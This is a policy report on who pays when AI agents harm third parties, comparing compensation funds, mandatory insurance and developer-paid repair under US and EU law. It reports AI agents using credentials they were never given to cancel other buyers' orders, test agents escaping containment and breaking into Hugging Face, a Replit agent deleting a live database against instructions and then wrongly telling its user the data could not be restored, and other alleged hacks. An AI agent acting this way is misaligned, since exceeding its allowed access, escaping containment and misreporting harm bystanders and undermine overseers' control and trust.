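# Compensation funds, mandatory insurance and developer-paid repair for harms caused by AI agents

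## What do compensation, restitution, insurance and a fund mean here?

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, plans its own steps and takes actions such as sending messages, moving money or changing files. Businesses use agents to order stock, answer customers and write software. Agents also make mistakes, some of which cost money to people who never agreed to deal with an agent. Those people could be paid in three main ways: from a compensation fund to which the industry contributes, through insurance that AI companies would have to buy, or through repair paid for by the company that built the AI. All three have been used in other fields. The United States, for instance, has paid for vaccine injuries from an industry-financed fund since the 1980s, and companies that lose their customers' data often pay for the clean-up as part of a settlement.

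### Developer, deployer and third party

Suppose a restaurant chain has an AI agent buy flour before a holiday weekend. The agent finds that a mill has promised its stock to other buyers. It uses a password from an old email to get into the mill's ordering system and cancels those buyers' orders to free up the flour. The mill notices and refuses to sell to the chain, but by then the other buyers have gone elsewhere and the mill has lost $40,000 in sales.

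The developer is the company that trained the AI model inside the agent. The deployer is the company or person that puts the agent to work, here the restaurant chain. One company can be both, as when a developer runs its own agents. A third party, here the mill, is someone an agent harms who has no contract with the agent's developer or deployer. The agent itself cannot pay anybody and "can owe nothing" (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026), so any duty has to fall on a person or a company.

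The missing contract matters in practice. Had the agent cancelled the chain's own orders with the mill, the mill could have tried to enforce them against the chain, because an order that an agent places within the scope of its job binds the deployer. People with a contract can also agree in advance who will bear which loss, and charge for it, which strangers cannot do. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a survey for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, raises the idea of a rule that would shield developers from claims by their own customers but leave them liable to bystanders. Under that rule, the reporter who found that OpenAI's Operator agent had spent $31.43 of his money on eggs without permission would count as a customer, and the mill would count as a bystander.

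This report covers harm that agents do by acting in the world, including agents that a developer is only testing, if they reach systems outside the test. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagine researchers who ask a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The owners of those machines are third parties, just as the mill is, even though nobody had sold or released anything. The report does not cover payments to writers and artists whose work developers copied as training data, because that dispute is about how a company made its model and would exist even if no agent ever acted.

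### Ways of making good a loss

Compensation is money that makes up for a victim's loss, whoever pays it. A fine is not compensation, because the money normally goes to a government. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) counted the two separately when they classified the responses to 1,060 incidents involving AI of all kinds. They found compensation in 65 cases, about 6%, and fines, criminal charges or dismissals in 114. In just over half, the company or person responsible issued a public statement. These figures are rough because the incidents come mainly from news reports, which miss private settlements, and because a language model did much of the classification.

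Restitution comes at the expense of the party responsible, and lawyers use the word in two senses, both listed in Merriam-Webster's *restitution* entry. It can mean making good an injury to the victim, with the amount based on the victim's loss, or returning an unjust gain, with the amount based on that gain. *Unjust Enrichment*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, uses the word only in the second sense but concedes that scholars have never agreed on the terms.

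The two measures can give very different sums. In one of the survey's examples, a railway company had agreed with the Swinomish tribe to run no more than 350 train cars a week across the tribe's land, but ran more than 1,200. The tribe had not alleged material harm to the land, so a payment based on its loss would probably have been small, while one based on the railway's profit from the extra traffic could have been substantial. In the flour case, the mill lost $40,000, while the developer earned perhaps a few dollars in usage fees. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes proposals that courts strip AI developers of profits they made unjustly at other people's expense. That remedy alone would pay almost nothing for a loss like the mill's.

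Remediation means repairing the damage itself, for example by reinstating the cancelled orders, restoring the records or changing the password. Quick remediation can make compensation unnecessary. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) allows for this with deleted files. If a company restores them, or the victim can download them again for free, there may be no loss to compensate. The mill might have lost nothing if someone had reinstated its orders within the hour, but after a week only money would help.

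### When the law makes someone pay

Funds and insurance policies are sources of money. Whether anyone owes that money to a third party is a separate question that usually depends on tort law, which lets people sue those who harm them even without a contract.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. To win, the mill would have to show that the developer was careless and that this caused its loss. Evidence that the developer had skipped a safety test its competitors routinely run would help, since courts generally treat a departure from industry practice as a strong sign of carelessness. Everyone owes a duty of reasonable care to the people they foreseeably put at risk, which makes negligence the natural claim for a stranger. But the duty chiefly concerns injury to people and damage to property. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) explains that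 it extends to purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. The mill lost only sales, so in most American courts its negligence claim would probably fail, however careless the developer had been.

Strict liability means that whoever causes harm must pay for it, even if they took reasonable care. American courts apply it to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect them to be slow to add others.

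Product liability makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay for harm that the defect causes. In the United States it mixes rules that ignore fault with rules that come close to negligence, although people often describe it as strict. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. Ramakrishnan doubts that product liability reaches a model that its developer uses only internally, which is a further problem when a test agent causes the harm.

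European law is clearer on the first point. The new directive treats software as a product and an AI developer as a manufacturer, and it applies to anything that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant need not show carelessness but must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A court will presume a defect if, for example, the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Only human beings can claim compensation, and only for injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they do not use for work. The mill therefore cannot claim, both because it is a company and because its loss is purely financial. A person might well have a claim if the same agent had deleted their family photographs.

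The directive's drafters call strict liability "no-fault liability", which is easy to confuse with a no-fault scheme. A no-fault scheme pays victims without proof that anyone was careless, and it can do so without a defendant. Under strict liability, the victim always has to find the right company, bring a claim against it and hope that it can pay.

### Three mechanisms, four questions

A compensation fund is a pool of money, usually raised by a levy on an industry, that pays victims under set rules. It is often a no-fault scheme. Insurance here means liability insurance, under which the insurer pays what the developer legally owes to others, up to a limit. The mill, as the victim, might also have a policy on its own business, but it would have paid the premium itself. Developer-paid repair covers both remediation and restitution that the developer pays for with its own money, whether voluntarily,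 in a settlement or under an order.

| | Compensation fund | Mandatory insurance | Developer-paid repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays in? | Developers as a group, through a levy; deployers too, if the rules include them | Each developer, through premiums to an insurer | The developer whose agent did the harm |
| When do they pay? | Usually before harm, at regular intervals | Premiums before harm; any share of the loss that the policy leaves to the developer comes after | After harm, unless the law makes developers set money aside |
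| Who can claim? | Anyone whose loss the fund's rules cover | Anyone with a good legal claim against the developer | Anyone whom the developer agrees, or a court or regulator orders it, to put right |
| What must the victim prove? | A loss of a covered kind, with an AI agent as its cause; usually no carelessness | Whatever the law of liability demands, often carelessness | Whatever the developer asks for, or the full legal case if it refuses |

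The mill shows why the last two rows matter. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists policies that developers may already hold, including "technology errors and omissions" cover, which might pay if someone sues over a negligently built agent. But liability insurance covers only the developer's legal liability, so if the mill has no good claim against the developer, even a generous policy will pay it nothing. According to *Acting with AI* (2026), insurance settles who pays but leaves open who is responsible and why.

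A fund could help the mill more if its rules cover the loss. Haykel argues that a no-fault fund need only verify that harm occurred and that it falls into a covered category. He suggests business disruption from an agent's errors as one such category, but a government could leave it out to keep the levy low. A fund can also supplement liability instead of replacing it. The European Parliament and Council let member states use or set up compensation schemes for victims of defective products when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent, preferably without public money.

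With developer-paid repair, the mill depends heavily on the developer's goodwill. In the cases Xiao and colleagues examined, companies or their lawyers typically decided whether to pay and on what terms, and the victims had little say.

A levy or premium can be flat, meaning everyone pays the same amount, or risk-based, meaning riskier payers are charged more. Recourse is the right of a fund or insurer that has paid a victim to recover the money from whoever caused the harm. For example, a fund might pay the mill its $40,000 this month and seek that money from the developer next year. Correlated losses are many losses that come from one cause at about the same time. A fault in a widely used model could cause thousands of purchasing agents to cancel orders in the same week, and the claims might exhaust a fund or an insurer. A backstop is a promise, usually by a government, to pay losses above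 what private money covers.

### Paying victims and preventing harm

Every scheme is meant to compensate victims and prevent harm. It should pay enough victims, in full or nearly so, before the delay ruins them, and it should give the people who could prevent harm a reason to do so. Tort law is supposed to do both at once, because the victim's compensation comes from the party that could have been more careful.

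A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. Such a company lacks the full incentive to prevent that harm, and its victims are not fully compensated. Insurance or a fund can make up the missing compensation but still leave the incentive weak because of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Haykel warns that developers may spend too little on safety if they know that a collective fund will pay for the resulting harm.

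A fund can compensate victims in full while giving developers too little reason to prevent harm. Suppose ten developers finance a fund that pays victims $100 million a year, and each contributes an equal share of $10 million. One of them could add a check that stops its agents from using passwords nobody gave them. The check would cost $3 million a year and prevent $8 million of harm. The fund's payments would then fall to $92 million and each contribution to $9.2 million, so the developer would spend $3 million to save itself $800,000, while the other nine would share the remaining $7.2 million of savings. On financial grounds alone, it would not add the check. If it had to pay for the harm its own agents caused, the same $3 million would save it $8 million. The fund pays victims in full whether or not the developer adds the check, so a government that looked only at payments would consider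 the fund a success.

"Pricing risk in" means treating expected harm as a fixed cost of business, so that preventing it saves the payer little or nothing. Haykel counts clearer costs among the advantages of no-fault schemes, since developers could plan for them and set their prices accordingly. A charge can be predictable and still fall when a developer's agents do less harm, and risk-based premiums and recourse are both meant to make it do so. How strongly developers would respond is a question for economics and for the record of older schemes.

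A policy can also prevent harm without compensating the victim. A regulator could fine the developer $8 million a year until it added the check. The fine would prevent the harm as well as any liability rule could, but if the mill had lost its $40,000 before the developer added the check, it would not get the money back.

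## Who pays today when an AI agent causes harm?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and spent roughly two and a half days breaking into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI about the test, so it was in the same position as the flour mill. Some of its customers had an even more distant connection to OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

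### What Hugging Face asked for

Within a week of OpenAI announcing the breach, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked it to publish the agents' full traces, a record of every action they took and every system they touched. He also asked it to commit $100 million worth of computing power so that Hugging Face's community could build defences against cyberattacks. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026).

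Neither request is for compensation in the ordinary sense. Delangue asked for computing power rather than cash, and he did not present the $100 million as the cost of investigating and cleaning up the breach. The computing power would go toward future security, including for people the agents never affected.

Delangue also made clear that he did not want to sue. In a CNN interview quoted in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* (Novak, 2026), he described "good conversations" with OpenAI and called Hugging Face a "tiny startup" of about 200 people, with neither the legal resources nor the will to fight in court. He added that the attack was a crime and that companies responsible for such mistakes should be held accountable.

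OpenAI has since published technical and independent reports on the incident and says it has strengthened its safeguards. There is no public sign that it has provided the computing power or paid Hugging Face anything. Unless the two companies settled privately or an insurer covered part of the cost, Hugging Face has paid for the clean-up itself.

A lawsuit would have had some chance of success. California's computer crime law lets the owner of a computer system sue someone who knowingly accesses it without permission, and recover the reasonable cost of checking for damage. A federal law also allows such suits when the intrusion was intentional and the losses reach $5,000. Both laws cover purely financial loss, which ordinary negligence law mostly does not, so they might help the flour mill too.

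The word "knowingly" would be hard to prove. Courts normally decide what a company knew by looking at what its employees knew, and they have no settled way to treat what an AI agent "knew". OpenAI's staff meant to keep the test isolated, so Hugging Face would have to persuade a court either that the agents' conduct counts as OpenAI's own or that people at OpenAI knew enough about the danger.

### Lawsuits over the breach

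On 29 September 2026, a nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco, though not to recover Hugging Face's money. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST alleges both that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems and that employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness".

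LASST wants an injunction, a court order that would bar OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission, or causing such access. The order would also bar OpenAI from unfair business practices that threaten serious harm to the public. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes it would push the whole industry to change how it develops models. OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

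California's Unfair Competition Law lets a private party sue if an unfair practice cost it money or property. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that an organisation can meet this test by showing that it diverted staff time to respond to the practice. LASST can sue only because of this rule, and it says that OpenAI's conduct diverted its work and resources. But private plaintiffs cannot win damages under the law, only an injunction and restitution of what the defendant took from them. OpenAI took no money from Hugging Face, so even if Hugging Face had joined the suit, the law would not have covered its clean-up costs.

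California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the same law. He also argues that the company has created a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares. Xinhua reports that he wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. He is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities he has sued, restitution of improperly obtained money or property, and the surrender of any profits from the violations. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's spokesperson as replying that the state seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

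The size of the penalties depends on what the court counts as a violation. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests. If the court counted 80 violations by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted each of the 700 agents instead, they would total $3.5 million. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety. If the court counted a violation for each of a million misled Californians, the total would be $5 billion. The penalties would go to government, not to Hugging Face.

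The nuisance claim could raise money for repairs. California courts ordered three companies that had promoted lead paint to pay into a fund for removing it from older homes, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Such a fund pays to remove a continuing hazard, and people it has already harmed must claim separately. A similar order might require OpenAI to pay for better isolation of its tests, or perhaps for the kind of defences Delangue asked for, although no court has yet applied the idea to AI agents.

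Bonta's complaint also alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. Some of the others may have harmed nobody outside the company, but a third party cannot claim for an intrusion it has never heard about. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents on the Hugging Face breach. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint effort by states to obtain more information.

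Four other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November, again seeking an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that agents affected several other organisations. It alleges that one agent tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, another got into an Australian government healthcare database, a third sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia, and a fourth got around a paywall protecting vote count data in Georgia. None of these organisations is a plaintiff. Most of them probably lost mainly staff time, which is hard to value and rarely worth a lawsuit.

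If these suits succeed, they could prevent a good deal of harm. They would do little for Hugging Face's own losses.

### Small losses

The best-known payment for an AI system's mistake is much smaller. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about discounted fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. Moffatt took the dispute to the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small disputes, where Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and in February 2024 ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

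Moffatt won because he had advantages that many third parties would lack. He was a customer, so Air Canada clearly owed him a duty to give accurate information. He had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. The tribunal was cheap and did not require a lawyer, which matters when only a few hundred dollars are in dispute. His claim was against the deployer, so he did not need to find out who had built the technology or why it failed. The chatbot was also not an agent in the full sense, since it only gave him wrong information.

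In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out a coding agent from Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing what they want. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data, which he later recovered. Replit's chief executive apologised, offered him a refund and announced changes, including separating test databases from live ones.

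Replit responded quickly and sensibly without any court involvement. It had strong commercial reasons to do so, since Lemkin was a paying customer with a large online following and his posts about the incident had spread widely. The executives in the database were third parties. If Lemkin had not recovered the records and one of them had lost business as a result, Replit would have had much less reason to offer that person anything.

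A man in Australia told his agent to get him a place in a fitness class that was already full. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed another customer to make room for him. That bystander lost perhaps the price of a class. Claiming it back would cost more than that even if the law were entirely clear, so nobody would hire a lawyer over it. If agents did this to a million people, the total loss could run to tens of millions of dollars, and the developer might still pay nothing.

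The wider record suggests that payment is unusual. The 65 incidents in which Xiao and colleagues found compensation make up 6.13% of their sample, and most of the sample did not involve agents. The figure doesn't show how many victims received money or whether it covered their losses. The rate for ordinary losses may be lower still, because companies are probably more willing to pay when a case gets press coverage, and minor losses like the missed fitness class usually go unreported and so never enter the sample.

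### How contracts move the loss

Developers limit what they owe to their own customers. OpenAI's business terms cap its total liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Suppose the restaurant chain pays OpenAI $1,500 a month for the model behind its purchasing agent. If the chain had to pay the mill its $40,000 and then showed that OpenAI had broken the contract, it could recover at most $18,000 from OpenAI and would have to cover the other $22,000 itself.

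Like other large developers, OpenAI promises to cover some claims that outsiders bring against its customers, but these promises mostly concern intellectual property. If a novelist sued the chain because the model had reproduced a protected text, OpenAI might pay for the defence and the damages. It has made no comparable promise to cover the chain if an agent cancels a stranger's orders. Developers still rarely promise broader compensation, and some insurers now exclude AI from their ordinary business policies, so a deployer may have to bear the loss itself.

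A cap does not bind the mill, which never agreed to it. If the mill had a good claim against OpenAI, it could seek the full $40,000. But in business terms that OpenAI published in 2023, customers agreed to cover third-party claims arising from the applications they built with its models. Under a clause like that, OpenAI could then seek the money from the restaurant chain.

A contract that leaves the cost with the deployer is reasonable when the harm comes from careless deployment. The chain chose to let an agent place orders, and it could have required a human to approve anything unusual. A developer with millions of customers cannot check how each of them uses its model. The contract works badly when the cause is a fault in the model itself, such as a tendency to use any password it finds, because the chain cannot retrain the model and probably does not know about the fault. Large customers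 can negotiate better terms, but a small restaurant business usually has to accept the standard ones.

None of this applied in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was both developer and deployer and had no customer to share the cost. In that respect, harm from a developer's own test is a simpler case than harm from an ordinary commercial deployment.

### When the developer runs out of money

Character.AI, which offered conversations with AI characters, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion, and it had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. In early December the company said that a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Bankruptcy law treats claims concerning users of a companion service in much the same way as claims concerning strangers harmed by an agent.

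When a company files for bankruptcy in the United States, lawsuits against it normally stop, and anyone with a claim must submit it to the bankruptcy court. Lenders with security over the company's assets are paid first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy and priority debts such as some unpaid wages and taxes. People with injury claims usually come after all of these, alongside suppliers with unpaid bills.

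As a rough example with invented debts, suppose a developer's assets sell for $32 million, and secured lenders and other priority creditors take $20 million. That leaves $12 million for suppliers and victims, who are together owed $120 million, so each receives ten cents on the dollar. The mill would get $4,000 of its $40,000, perhaps after a year or two.

Victims can sometimes recover more if the company had liability insurance that covers the claim, because the insurer may pay them separately from the other creditors. They may also find another defendant. Families who sued Character.AI also sued Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. Most third parties would have no such alternative.

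The buyer in this kind of sale usually takes the assets free of earlier claims, so the product can keep earning money for its new owner while victims wait for a share of the sale price. Character.AI says its service will keep running. The process also creates a conflict over data, because users' conversations might have been among the company's more valuable assets, and selling them could have raised more money for creditors, including injured users. Forty-two attorneys general objected to selling the conversations. The company now says user data will move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

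OpenAI and Anthropic are far larger and could easily compensate the mill. Small developers, and the many start-ups that deploy other companies' models, are more likely to be unable to pay. Even the largest developers could not pay in full if an agent caused harm that exceeded their assets.

### American law and the preference for liability

President Trump's administration has largely chosen lawsuits over new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new regulation. On 9 October 2026, the administration's new AI task force told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". It threatened unspecified consequences for companies that failed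 to do so.

A serious argument for liability is that a developer that expects to pay for harm can look for the cheapest way to prevent it, while a regulator has to guess in advance which precautions will matter. But this depends on victims being able to win their cases. Eastland found legal experts who doubted that existing laws are strong enough, and she found few precedents on who must pay for harm caused by a rogue agent or how careful a developer has to be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told her it was still unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm.

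Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects courts not to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Axios, which interviewed him, notes that carelessness is harder to prove while the industry is still working out what counts as reasonable practice. Calo still thinks negligence law can push developers towards better testing, much as it has in computer security.

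Fault may be easier to prove than it first appears. Anat Lior of Drexel University points out that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault without examining the software. The mill could make a similar argument, since a properly built purchasing agent does not cancel strangers' orders. But it would still face the more basic problem that its loss is purely financial. Lior also thinks that frontier developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, with a share for companies that host or deploy the model if their choices contributed to the harm. When several companies are involved, a victim may have to sue them all and let the court divide the damages.

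A California law signed in 2025 bars defendants from arguing that they aren't liable because the AI acted on its own. Developers can still argue that they took reasonable care or that someone else caused the loss. Because the law only removes a defence, it helps victims who already have a claim but doesn't create one for kinds of loss that the courts do not recognise.

Courts are also starting to decide whether AI systems are products. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's claims against Character.AI over her son's death go forward, and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. The state of Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 on ten counts, including negligence and product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Both cases concern harm to people who used a chatbot. A ruling for the plaintiffs would make it easier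 for people physically injured by an AI agent to sue. It would help companies with only financial losses much less, because product liability, like negligence, generally does not cover such losses.

### European law

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that might have helped such companies. It would have kept each country's rules on fault but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to hand over evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the AI did. Businesses as well as individuals could have used it. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so.

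A business in Europe therefore still depends on national law, which varies a good deal. French law in principle lets a victim recover any loss that another person's fault has caused, including a purely financial one. German law is much more restrictive and generally protects specific interests such as health and property. A mill near Stuttgart could recover nothing for the same cancelled orders that would entitle a mill near Lyon to full payment.

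Individuals will soon be able to claim under the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products released from 9 December 2026. An agent released before then stays under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. If the developer later changes the agent substantially, for instance through a major update, the updated version counts as a new product and the new rules apply. Developers update their models often, so most commercial agents should come under the new rules before long.

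The directive covers injuries including death and medically recognised psychological harm, but not damage to the defective product itself. It drops the 1985 directive's €500 minimum for property damage, which should help people with small claims. Companies cannot use a contract to limit what they owe under the directive, so a developer's twelve-month cap would have no effect on an injured person's claim.

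Few of the losses described above would qualify for compensation under the new directive, even if they had happened in Europe after it applied. Moffatt and the person who missed the fitness class lost only money or a booking. Lemkin's database was for business use. Hugging Face is a company, and OpenAI would also have a defence because it had not put the agents on the market when they broke in. The families who sued Character.AI would have the best chance, because the directive covers death and psychological harm, but they would still need a defendant with enough money to pay them.

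## When does having to pay make a developer more careful?

Guido Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should keep down the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. Preventing every road accident would mean giving up cars, which almost nobody wants. Calabresi proposed charging the cost of accidents to whoever can avoid them most cheaply, because that party will then compare the cost of accidents with the cost of prevention and choose the lower. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, scholars increasingly agree that for AI this party is the developer, though a deployer can surely avoid some accidents more cheaply.

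A developer that has to pay for harm will keep spending on safety until another dollar spent cuts its expected payment (the size of the payment multiplied by the chance of having to make it) by only a dollar. Its incentive to be careful therefore depends on how much taking more care lowers that expected payment. For example, a developer that owes $1 billion a year whatever it does has no more reason to be careful than one that owes nothing.

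### A $50 billion accident

Suppose a developer's agents have a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that costs third parties $50 billion, perhaps by corrupting the records of several large banks at once. For $100 million a year, the developer could do safety work that cuts the chance to 1%. Expected harm would fall from $1 billion a year to $500 million. Society would gain five times what the work costs, so the developer ought to do it.

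If the developer had to pay for the whole accident, and could, the safety work would save it the same $500 million, so it would do the work. But suppose it has $2 billion in assets and no insurance. The accident would bankrupt it, so the most it can lose is $2 billion. Its expected loss is $40 million a year without the safety work (2% of $2 billion) and $20 million with it. The work would cost $100 million and save the developer only $20 million, so it doesn't do it.

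This is called the judgment-proof problem. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell used a mathematical model to show that under strict liability a firm with very few assets takes no care, and that once assets pass a certain level, care rises with them. In the example, the developer would need $10 billion at stake before the safety work paid for itself.

A negligence rule does somewhat better, because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts counted the safety work as reasonable care, doing it would cut the developer's expected payment from $40 million to zero. Having $5 billion at stake would then be enough to justify the work financially, but this developer has less than that. A court would also need to know that the work was available and worth its cost.

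*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal services as a classic case of this problem, since young companies with limited funds often provide them. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could clearly survive a sudden $20 billion liability, but most start-ups probably could not, with Anthropic a possible exception. The $2 billion developer in the example is more like one of those start-ups, or a small company that deploys someone else's model.

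Assets can also understate what the owners have to lose. Suppose they expect future profits worth $30 billion today. Bankruptcy usually wipes out shareholders, even if the product continues under a new owner, as Character.AI's product is due to do. An accident would then cost the owners $32 billion. Halving the chance of one would save them $320 million, so they would pay for the safety work even without insurance. But the wish to keep the company alive can also reduce safety. A start-up that is more likely to fail from lack of sales than from a lawsuit may cut its safety budget to survive, taking even less care than its assets alone would suggest.

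### Premiums and levies

Now suppose the law makes the developer insure against the full $50 billion, and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss. The premium is $1 billion a year without the safety work and $500 million with it, so the developer does the work. It would not have bought this policy voluntarily, because it has only $2 billion to lose and 96% of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell credits Calabresi with first stressing this reason why firms underinsure.

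Compulsory insurance works this way only if the insurer can see what the developer does. In Shavell's model, compulsory full cover leads to the right level of care when insurers can observe care, and to no care when they cannot. Suppose the safety work cost only $10 million. The uninsured developer would do it, because it would save $20 million. A fully insured developer whose premium was $1 billion either way would skip it, and the accident would be twice as likely as without insurance.

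Insurers can usually check a firm's equipment more easily than its conduct. Shavell contrasts safety devices, which an insurer may be able to verify cheaply, with the training of a nuclear plant's operators. An AI developer's insurer could probably confirm that tests run on an isolated network, but would find it much harder to tell whether engineers investigate strange results.

A premium can be too high or too low overall and still give the right incentive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* distinguishes a premium's level from its slope, the rate at which it falls as the policyholder takes more care. If the insurer overcharged the developer by $200 million whether or not it did the safety work, the work would still save the developer $500 million.

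A flat levy stays the same however careful a developer is, so the developer in the example would save nothing by doing the safety work. Trout (2024) describes a similar arrangement for American nuclear power in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. The government set each plant's fee for public cover by multiplying its maximum power output by a fixed number, so operators could lower the fee by building a smaller plant, but not by running it more safely.

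A fund could instead divide the industry's total expected losses among developers by market share. Each developer would then keep only its own share of any saving, so this developer would do the safety work only if its share were above 20%. A rival with a share below 20% would not do the same work, even if its agents were equally dangerous.

Collecting the levy only after an accident would weaken the incentive to be careful. A developer with a 20% share would owe $10 billion but could pay only the $2 billion it has, so its saving from the safety work would drop back to $20 million.

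| Arrangement | Expected yearly cost without the safety work | With it | Saving | Does the developer spend $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays and can afford to | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million | Yes |
| Developer pays but has only $2 billion | $40 million | $20 million | $20 million | No |
| Full insurance, fully risk-based premium | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million | Yes |
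| Full insurance, insurer cannot observe care | $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing | No |
| Fund with a flat levy | Same levy | Same levy | Nothing | No |
| Fund sharing losses in advance, 10% market share | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | No |
| Fund sharing losses in advance, 30% market share | $300 million | $150 million | $150 million | Yes |

The insurance rows assume that victims have a good legal claim. If the developer owes the banks nothing, its insurer expects to pay nothing and has no reason to charge more for dangerous agents. Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, object to its suggestion that insurance alone would make companies bear their own costs.

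### Care and activity

A driver can cause fewer accidents by driving more carefully or by driving less. Economists call how carefully someone drives "care" and how much they drive "activity". For a developer, care includes testing and safeguards, while activity is how many agents it runs and how much work they do.

A flat levy doesn't make a developer more careful, but it can reduce how much its agents are used. Suppose the fund charges a few cents for each task an agent performs. The developer raises its prices, and customers use its agents 10% less. If the chance of the accident is proportional to use, it falls from 2% to 1.8%, which prevents $100 million of expected harm a year. Customers lose the value of the tasks they no longer have agents do. A flat annual fee would not reduce use in this way, because it doesn't rise with the number of tasks, though it might drive some companies out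 of business.

A levy per task is flawed because it treats safe and dangerous agents alike. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor at Touro University who once campaigned for a carbon tax, compares taxing AI with taxing carbon. Every ton of carbon dioxide released at a given time does the same damage, so a tax per ton works well, but two AI systems of the same size can differ enormously in how dangerous they are. Weil would rather tax misalignment, the tendency of a system to pursue goals its makers did not intend, than AI in general.

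Liability rules also affect how much of an activity takes place. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the two rules, counting both the benefits and the harm of an activity. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care does not pay for the accidents that still happen. In the example, $500 million of expected harm a year remains after the safety work. If the agents earn $200 million a year in profit, the developer will keep selling them under negligence. Under strict liability with full insurance, the developer would stop because the $500 million premium would exceed the profit.

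In negligence cases, courts rarely consider whether an activity was worth its risks. Weil points out that a court asks whether a driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians. He expects courts to be equally unwilling to say that a developer should have built a different kind of system.

Stopping is not always the right result, because the agents might be worth far more to their users than the $200 million the developer earns. Schwartzstein and Shleifer show that replacing lawsuits with regulation can be efficient where society gains much more from an activity than the company does. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, worries instead that the people strict liability protects may pay more for insurance against injury than the extra safety is worth to them. This objection seems weaker for third parties such as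 the flour mill, which do not buy the developer's product and so do not pay its higher prices.

### Untraced harm, races and short careers

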